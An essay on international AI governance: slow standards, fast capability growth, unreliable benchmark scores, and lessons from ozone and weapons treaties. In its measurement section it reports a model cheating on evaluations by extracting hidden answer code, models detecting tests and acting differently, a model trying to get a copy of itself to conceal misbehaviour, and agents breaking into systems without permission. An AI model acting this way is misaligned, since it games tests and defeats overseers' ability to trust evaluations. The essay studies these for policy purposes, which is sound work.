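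Narrow rules may also be more burdensome than they seem. Keeping dangerous biological knowledge from terrorists would mean withholding some open models, and many of the best open models are Chinese. Controlling runaway agents would burden American companies most, since their agents caused the known break-ins of 2026. The two countries could therefore trade concessions. China could require its developers to test open models for dangerous abilities before publishing them, and the United States could require its companies to report escaped agents within hours. Each government could do this through its own law, without admitting foreign inspectors, and would get something it wants from the other.

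## Can common standards keep up with AI, and can compliance be measured?

Even if the United States and China traded those concessions, someone would have to specify which tests count and what score is too high. The rule would have to suit the models that existed when it took effect, which might be very different from the ones its drafters knew. Different testers would also have to get roughly the same result from the same model. Both requirements are difficult to meet, even for states that want the same thing.

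### How long does it take to write a rule?

An international technical standard usually takes about three years to develop. According to a training course from Standard Norge, Norway's standards body, an ISO standard can take up to 36 months, including 24 to reach the draft that national bodies vote on. The Enterprise Engagement Alliance's *Enterprise Engagement and ISO Standards eBook* also gives three years as the average. On Standard Norge's default timetable, the ballots and a translation alone take about 40 weeks, so a standard would take most of a year even if the experts agreed on everything from the first day.

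Technical standards can be late even after governments have agreed on the law, as the EU's AI Act shows. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025, and that they missed both this deadline and a second one in August 2025. When Euronews (2025) asked about the delay into 2026, a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission might consider temporary alternatives if needed.

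In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they wanted a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and aimed to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. They also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus, which is the main purpose of the slow procedure.

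One standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The others were still unfinished. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission also has to review each published standard before it has any legal effect under the Act. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

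Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, blames the delay on a complex task, the standards bodies' limited resources, an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements that no existing international work covers. A world body would probably have all these problems and also have to manage rivalry between its members. European legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because companies had no standards to follow.

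The time needed for a treaty varies much more. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1980 to 1992, and it entered into force in 1997. The Paris Agreement took four years to negotiate and less than a year to take effect. The Montreal Protocol took nine months of formal talks and entered into force about 15 months later, although it built on a framework convention from 1985. So a treaty can be quick if governments feel some urgency and have done the groundwork. The Council of Europe's AI convention is less encouraging. More than a year after it opened for signature, it still lacked the five ratifications it needed to enter into force.

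A technology can also change while legislators are writing the rules. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the European Parliament added one during the negotiations, which were under way when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Nine doublings in three years

METR measures AI progress by estimating a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time skilled people need to do the task, and most of the tasks are in software. In recent years the horizon of the best models has doubled about every four months. If that trend continued while a standard was developed over three years, the horizon would double about nine times and end up roughly 500 times as long.

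*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the technology news site The Information, that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Multiplying 40 hours by 512 gives 20,480 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work. There are several reasons not to take this as a forecast.

The growth rate of METR's time horizon has changed over time. Faisal gives METR's newest doubling time as 3.6 months, which would multiply the horizon by 1,024 in three years. At the pre-2024 rate of about threefold a year, it would grow by a factor of 27. The recent trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons of individual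 models were much less certain, and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

Doublings of a time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For AI, tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

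The largest doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI and found that, from June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would suggest. METR has begun to test this kind of work too. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR, whose staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

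Progress could also speed up while a committee is working. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times as fast. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considered this number very uncertain.

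Even the slow estimate is a problem for someone drafting a standard. Suppose the best model can do one-hour hacking tasks when drafting begins, and the committee decides that a model becomes dangerous when it can do eight-hour tasks. If the length of task the best model can do doubles every four months, it passes that threshold after one year. If the standard comes out two years after that, even models two years behind the frontier will have passed the threshold, and a rule meant for a handful of companies may apply to dozens. At the pre-2024 rate, the best model would still pass the threshold about a year before publication.

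### One model, several scores

A capability threshold also needs a score that testers can agree on. Two cases from 2026 show how much a score can depend on the way testers set up a test or count results.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (software that connects a model to a test). The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long sessions so that the model can reuse earlier work. Some of the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* are below.

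| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. Astra scored far higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. The higher scores also cost less.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people soon compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with clear labels.

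OpenAI's staff were puzzled by Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, and then tripled them by enabling two settings, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Scores on a test of cyberattack would also depend on the setup. For a safety rule, the higher score is probably the right one, since a criminal would use whichever setup worked best. A common setup is fairer for comparing companies, but it can hide what a model is able to do. Testers also may not know the best setup yet, so a model could pass a safety test and then exceed the limit a month later without having changed.

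METR (2026) also had trouble measuring Sol's time horizon, because Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which put Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

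If a treaty set its threshold at 40 hours, Sol would fall below it by one method and above it by the other two, and either result could be reported honestly. It isn't obvious which method a treaty should use. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, so METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring software skill. But a hacking test should detect the ability to find and exploit hidden weaknesses.

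METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying mainly on the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI had shared. That was a reasonable expert judgement, but a state would find it much harder to accept such a judgement about a rival's model, especially if the rival's company had supplied part of the evidence.

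Ordinary statistical uncertainty is also large. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If a standard set a threshold within that range, people could disagree in good faith about whether the model had crossed it.

### A low score proves little

Some of the questions used to test AI models are wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers had used for years to compare models, contained errors. They found errors in 57% of the questions they examined in the virology section, one of the subjects a regulator worried about pandemics would want to test. METR also removed flawed tasks when it updated its own task set in January 2026. Such errors can raise or lower a score, but they are a particular problem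 near the top of the scale, where a model that knows the subject may lose marks for correct answers.

Models may also notice that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and others from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to behave differently when they spot a test, which the 2025 results alone don't show. METR saw Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

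METR was somewhat reassured by how visible Sol's misconduct was, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. It says testers can't determine from an ordinary pre-release test whether the developer has fixed the problem or the model has become better at hiding it. To do that, they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

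Capability thresholds are better at justifying restrictions on a model than at proving that a model needs none. A model that carries out a difficult attack in a test is certainly capable of it, but one that fails may lack the ability, may have had a poor harness or too few attempts, or may have held back.

Drafters could allow for this with a safety margin. Suppose danger begins at a horizon of 40 hours and measurements may understate the horizon by a factor of 2.3. The rule would then have to apply from about 17 hours, or from about 9 if capability doubles during a four-month gap between tests. A margin that large would cover some models that are far from dangerous, and their developers would object with good reason.

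Deeper access helps, but it can create a problem of trust. METR saw unreleased models and interviewed staff at Anthropic, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers advance faster, which is itself a safety concern. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, and a foreign government would be in much the same position.

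### Changing the rules without a new treaty

International bodies in other industries have long dealt with changing technology by separating the lasting parts of an agreement from its technical detail. In aviation, the detail is in annexes to ICAO's founding convention. ICAO's council can change an annex by a two-thirds vote, and the change takes effect unless a majority of member states disapprove. No parliament has to ratify it. A state that can't or won't comply must tell ICAO how its own rules differ.

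International shipping made its safety rules easier to update by changing how governments accept amendments. Under the 1960 treaty on safety at sea, two-thirds of the parties had to formally accept an amendment, and those adopted between 1966 and 1973 never received enough acceptances. Under the 1974 treaty, most technical amendments are accepted unless enough governments object within a set period. Blocking one requires objections from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.

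An AI treaty could similarly establish the duty to test, the inspectors' right of access and the penalties, and list the tests, harnesses and thresholds in an annex. This would help a great deal, but the existing procedures are still slow for AI. An ICAO standard takes about two years from first proposal to adoption. A shipping amendment usually takes at least 18 months after adoption to take effect, which is four and a half doublings at four months each. An AI annex would need a faster process, such as the emergency power in MIRI's draft treaty to change thresholds immediately for 30 days.

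The faster standards can be updated, the more a state has to trust whoever controls the process. A government that joins would be accepting obligations it hasn't seen, perhaps written by a rival's experts. It might insist on a right to opt out, as in aviation. But if the United States or China opted out of the annex on testing, the treaty would lose much of its purpose. The Montreal Protocol offers a compromise. Its parties can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without new ratification, but adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment that states must ratify. Parties to an AI treaty could similarly let an expert body replace an outdated hacking test while still deciding for themselves whether to regulate a new kind of danger.

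Scheduled reviews would stop old thresholds from staying in force just because nobody revisited them. A threshold could lapse after six months unless the experts renewed it, and a test could be retired once most frontier models passed it. Compute thresholds also need regular review, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing. The AI Act already allows the Commission to change its compute threshold without rewriting the law. But every review reopens the argument over where the threshold should be. Companies will want it raised, people worried about catastrophe will want it lowered, and a body that decides by consensus may leave it unchanged. If thresholds lapse automatically, a single member of such a body could also end a rule by refusing to renew it.

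Another remedy is to rely less on scores and more on process duties, which specify what a company must do but not what result it must get. A process duty might require a company to look for the strongest harness, let outsiders repeat its tests, protect its models from theft and be able to shut them down. Such duties go out of date slowly and are easier to check, since an inspector can ask for records or watch a shutdown drill. This may be why the first European standard to appear was about quality management. But a company can follow every procedure and still release something dangerous, a weakness that Cihon and colleagues identified in certification. Regulators would also still need some test to decide when to tell a company to stop.

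Joint testing protocols could remove many of the accidental differences between scores. The AI safety institutes' exercises have shown that small differences in setup affect scores. A protocol would specify the version of the model, the harnesses, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and how to count cheating. Testers could then publish a range of scores instead of one number. With Sol, a protocol would at least have settled in advance which of METR's three values counted. But a developer that knows exactly how a test works can train its model to pass it. Some tasks would have to stay secret, and rival states would have to decide who kept them. Each state could contribute its own secret tasks, although hacking tasks might reveal what its intelligence services know.

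Mandatory incident reports cover what a model has already done, so they don't depend on predicting what it can do. A duty to report an agent that enters a system without permission would make sense whether the agent's time horizon was 11 hours or 270. Regulators would also learn from the reports where their tests had failed. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers after passing a safety test for hacking, they would know to replace that test.

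Companies may hide incidents if reporting them leads to punishment. American aviation has addressed this since 1976 by having NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, collect confidential reports. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. An AI scheme could offer leniency for fast reports and heavily fine concealment. It would still miss whatever companies fail to notice, and OpenAI took about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Incident reports are also of little use against a danger that must be stopped the first time, such as an engineered pandemic, so regulators would still need to test for such dangers, even if the tests are unreliable.

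## Do international agreements change what states do?

A rule achieves nothing if governments sign it but don't change what they do, even if it keeps up with AI and testers everywhere apply it the same way. Researchers have evaluated treaties in other fields for decades. They have found poor results on average, but results vary widely between kinds of treaty, and scholars disagree about how much to trust the average.

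### What 224 evaluations found

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) made the broadest attempt to measure what treaties achieve. They searched about 24,000 records for quantitative evaluations of treaties between more than two countries and found 224 studies. Only 82 reported enough detail to combine statistically, and these gave 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties.

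The outcomes ranged from trade to child labour and air pollution, so the researchers converted each result to a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). If a study finds that a treaty cut emissions by 6%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, the z-statistic is 3. Z-statistics make different results comparable, but they are also higher when estimates are more precise. A study that finds a cut of 1% with a standard error of 0.25 points gets a z-statistic of 4, although the effect is much smaller.

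Treaties on trade and finance fairly consistently had their intended effects. In the other five areas (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security), Hoffman and colleagues found no significant effect in the intended direction. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. For example, child labour seemed to increase in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. By contrast, one of the largest intended effects in the sample was a fall in child labour under a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them.

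The researchers also compared four treaty features: rules on sharing information, monitoring by an oversight body, a process for hearing complaints, and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that without enforcement, future treaties in these areas are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort".

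The finding that treaties work better with enforcement mechanisms would count against nearly every text that states have signed on AI, but the evidence for it is thin. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. So outside trade and finance, the finding depends on two environmental treaties, which may have done well for other reasons.

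Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, according to Poirier's *Do International Treaties Work?* in Nautilus. One likely reason is that states can retaliate against each other's violations. A government can answer a trading partner's illegal tariff with a tariff of its own, but it can't usefully answer another state's torture by torturing its own citizens. AI rules could be of either kind. A limit on training could rely on the threat of retaliation, as START did, but if a state let its companies sell untested chatbots to its own people, other states would have no obvious way to respond in kind.

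Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also tended to have larger effects, which fits the dilemma between breadth and depth. Effects were larger when researchers measured them from the date of signature than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. Alternatively, governments may sign when they have already decided to change.

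### Did the treaty cause the change?

The 53 treaties are a tiny and uneven sample of the more than 250,000 that exist, since researchers can only evaluate treaties that have data. The synthesis also excluded agreements between two countries, such as START, so it would have excluded any deal between just the United States and China. A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that a treaty failed, especially when there are few studies. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties either haven't worked or haven't been studied rigorously enough to show that they have, which is a weaker claim than the titles of both their publications make.

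It is harder to work out what states would have done without the treaty. Suppose countries that ratify a pollution treaty cut emissions by 20%, and the rest cut them by 5%. If the first group joined because they were already planning to cut emissions by 15%, the treaty added only 5 percentage points, not the 15-point difference between the groups.

Political scientists have argued about whether treaties change what states do even in finance, where the evidence that they do is strongest. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that states which accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments tended to follow it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of this was because the states that accepted the rule were already more likely to follow it. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared states that had been similar before some of them accepted the rule, and still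 found a meaningful effect, according to PoliSciData's summary.

A better comparison can also show that a treaty was more effective than it looked. Down To Earth lists the 1988 Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides among the less successful agreements in the synthesis. But after ten years, emissions in the countries that ratified it were 18% lower than in a "synthetic" control group, a weighted mix of other countries used to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. The difference was 22% for the 1985 Helsinki Protocol on sulphur dioxide, for which earlier analyses had found no effect.

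The most direct contrary evidence on human rights, Fariss (2017), *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights*, predates the synthesis. Fariss points out that monitors have become stricter over time. For example, a government might torture 100 people in 1985, of whom monitors learn of about 20, and 60 people in 2005, of whom they learn of about 40. Reported torture would double even though actual torture fell by 40%. After correcting for this change in monitoring, Fariss found that states that ratified human rights treaties respected those rights more.

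That removes much of the evidence that the treaties do harm, but it doesn't prove that they do good. According to The Journalist's Resource, Fariss's earlier work left open whether the treaties improved behaviour, governments that already respected rights were more likely to ratify them, or both. Joining a treaty doesn't seem to guarantee better behaviour, and averages across such different agreements seem to explain little about why some of them work. Individual cases are more useful for explaining that.

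### Three treaties with different powers

The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, and the other two treaties ban whole classes of weapon. They differ in how members check on each other and in what a state gains by joining.

| | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1989 | 1997 | 1975 |
| Who checks | Governments report; scientists also measure the air | The treaty's own inspectors | Nobody; governments exchange yearly reports |
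| Response to a breach | Help to comply, then possible loss of treaty rights | Loss of treaty rights, sanctions, referral to the Security Council | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council |
| Reward for joining | Trade in controlled goods; money for poorer states | Trade in some chemicals; training | A promise of cooperation in peaceful biology |

### How the ozone treaty made itself cheaper

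The Montreal Protocol phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances (*Lessons for COP30*), and every country eventually joined it (Scientific American, *How the Montreal Protocol Helped Save Earth from a Climate Time Bomb*). Before the protocol, many economists believed that states could not solve a problem like ozone depletion together (Jehn, 2026). Countries seemed to face a prisoner's dilemma over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1985 scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer that was much larger than they had expected, and governments signed the protocol two years later.

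The negotiators changed these incentives in two ways. Members restricted trade in CFCs, and in goods containing them, with countries that stayed out, so each new member made staying out more expensive. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and since 1991 a fund has paid the additional cost of converting their factories, more than $4 billion so far. China and India joined only after richer countries agreed to set up the fund.

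Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, disputes the common claim that the Montreal Protocol was easy because substitutes for CFCs were ready. She compared possible substitutes with molecules that had similar uses but were unrelated to ozone. In an earlier version of the paper, she found that after the agreement, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500%. A summary of her findings describes a series of agreements in which new research lowered the cost of compliance and let governments aim higher. The 1987 text required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1992, they agreed to stop almost completely by 1996.

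Patents measure effort, so these figures can't show how close companies were to a usable substitute in 1987. But they suggest that the treaty could work without finished substitutes, as long as there was a good chance that chemists would find some once companies had a reason to pay for the work. That chance and the trade limits that made it costly to stay out were probably the conditions that mattered most.

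The Montreal Protocol also had an unusual advantage, because scientists could detect violations without entering factories. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising, although governments had agreed to end production by 2010. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

### Inspectors in Syria

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit private chemical plants as well as military sites. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. But the states that owned most of these weapons had largely lost interest in using them.

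Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept using chemical weapons, including chlorine. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews five security agreements to draw lessons for AI. It reports that the OPCW, which oversees the convention, suspended Syria's rights as a member in 2021, but that Russia protected Syria in the Security Council and the matter remained largely unresolved.

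Chlorine shows how hard it is to control a material with ordinary uses. Inspectors could supervise the removal of Syria's nerve agents, but they couldn't take away the chlorine the country needed to clean its drinking water. The inspections worked best for governments that had already decided to give up their weapons and wanted others to believe them.

The convention has a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, which an accused state must accept at about 12 hours' notice. In the convention's first 25 years, no state requested one. A government may worry that inspectors will find nothing, or that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. When the United States determined that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, the OPCW considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and, as of 2024, had not carried out an official inspection. But Russia lost its seat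 on the OPCW's executive council when it stood for re-election.

### Fifty thousand people and no inspectors

The Soviet Union ran the largest known programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention while it was one of the three governments entrusted with the treaty's official documents. According to Wasil and colleagues, the programme, called Biopreparat, operated from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. It stockpiled huge quantities of pathogens, including anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some of them for delivery by intercontinental missile.

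Western governments learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was from two scientists who defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. An anthrax leak in 1979 had provided an earlier clue, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no international inspectors had the right to investigate.

Wasil and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of verification and the reliance on what states said about themselves. This is probably part of the explanation, because an organisation of that size would have struggled to deceive regular visitors for 18 years. Inspections might also have reassured the Soviet side, since Alibek later wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their own programme.

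But inspectors might not have stopped the programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections. Wasil and colleagues give two reasons. An American ambassador said that a violator could still hide work in places it didn't have to declare, and the government worried about exposing companies' secrets. Inspections intrusive enough to meet the first objection would have made the second worse. The convention still has no inspectors. It has a support unit with three full-time staff and a system of yearly reports that began in 1987.

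The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention does not, but they are too different in other ways for a comparison to show what effect inspections have. Syria used its chemical weapons on people, which left victims and witnesses, while the Soviet Union hid its biological programme in laboratories. Germs are also easier to regrow than a chemical arsenal is to rebuild. Members of both treaties cheated on a large scale. The clearest benefit of inspections was that they gave governments solid evidence about declared stockpiles. It is much less clear that they prevented a determined government from cheating.

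### Where AI is different

Wasil and colleagues draw similar lessons from their five cases, which also include the IAEA, the START treaties and a group of states that coordinate export controls. They think an AI agreement would need robust verification, technical staff who can keep up with new developments, benefits for members, and a balance between transparency and secrecy. Like Trager and colleagues, they suggest reserving seats for the leading AI states, as the OPCW's council does for states with advanced chemical industries. These recommendations are sensible, but all five agreements had at least one serious case of suspected or proven non-compliance, and the review doesn't estimate what states would have done without them. It is therefore stronger evidence of how agreements fail than of what makes them last.

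None of these cases closely matches AI. Governments owned the weapons that the chemical and biological treaties banned, so they could order officials to destroy them, whereas companies own most frontier models. The ozone treaty restricted private companies, but those companies could sell substitutes, and their customers could still buy refrigerators. How much a rule would hurt AI companies and their customers depends on which ability it tries to remove. Few paying customers would miss a model's advice on making a pathogen. But a general limit on capability would take away much of what customers pay for, and nobody has a substitute to sell them.

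AI also changes faster than the technologies covered by earlier treaties. Wasil and colleagues report that New START, the most recent treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, struggled to deal with hypersonic weapons, and that the Biological Weapons Convention struggled to deal with advances in synthetic biology. Those changes took years or decades, but an AI body would need engineers who could notice a breakthrough within months. The review warns that such people may prefer work with a more inspiring purpose than policing.

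People also disagree more about the danger of AI than they did about ozone loss. Any government's scientists could measure the ozone hole for themselves. The nearest equivalent for loss of control over AI is the break-in at Hugging Face, which did far less damage than people fear from more capable systems. Governments that think such damage is unlikely have less reason to accept costly rules than governments had in 1987.

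The trade in synthetic DNA may be a closer comparison because, like AI, it is a fast-changing private industry with dangerous uses. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that governments don't need a new treaty to require sellers to screen orders, because they could clarify that the Biological Weapons Convention and a binding 2004 Security Council resolution already require it. Consensus on expanded obligations would still be difficult, according to the paper. Governments could try the same approach for AI models that help people make biological weapons. They wouldn't have to negotiate a treaty from scratch, but they would still have to agree on how to check compliance.

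### Lessons for the proposed AI bodies

The synthesis by Hoffman and colleagues is discouraging for a **scientific panel**, since it found that neither information sharing nor oversight was associated with better results. The ozone case suggests that governments respond more to measured damage than to forecasts. A panel that quickly documents incidents may therefore have more influence than one that surveys expert opinion, but only after incidents have occurred.

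The general evidence on trade treaties, the Montreal Protocol, and the pressure that the FATF's lists and aviation audits put on states most strongly support a standards body backed by trade restrictions. That evidence applies less well to AI, which is harder to detect at a border than a banned chemical. Dugoua's results suggest that a firm date after which developers must prove that their models won't help make pathogens could lead companies to fund safety research they have had little reason to fund. This would work only if such research can succeed, and safety researchers know much less about what they are looking for than chemists did in 1987.

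An inspection agency would probably do well at confirming what states declare, as the OPCW and the IAEA have. It should not rely heavily on challenge inspections, which require one member to accuse another, because governments have been very reluctant to request them. Random visits would not require an accusation. The agency should also protect whistleblowers, since defectors uncovered what was missing from the Biological Weapons Convention's yearly reports.

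These treaties provide little evidence about a **joint laboratory**, because they mostly restrict what states may do and don't set up joint projects. But Dugoua's work suggests that states can redirect research by limiting a dangerous product, while leaving the research to competing companies.

A **fund for poorer countries** seems well worth having, but the Montreal Protocol's fund paid for compliance with a specific duty, which the UN's proposed AI fund would not do. The finding on small negotiating groups gives some support to a **club**, as does the Montreal Protocol, which about two dozen countries signed on the first day and every country later joined. But a club should not require consensus for every decision. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia, after invading Ukraine, used its position in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, to obstruct updates to the control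 lists. Other members had to coordinate their controls outside the group, which has no procedure for expelling members.

A bilateral agreement between the United States and China would avoid obstruction by third parties, but it could collapse over an unrelated dispute. New START allowed the United States and Russia to inspect each other's nuclear forces. Russia halted the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads, but without inspections neither could easily confirm the other's compliance.
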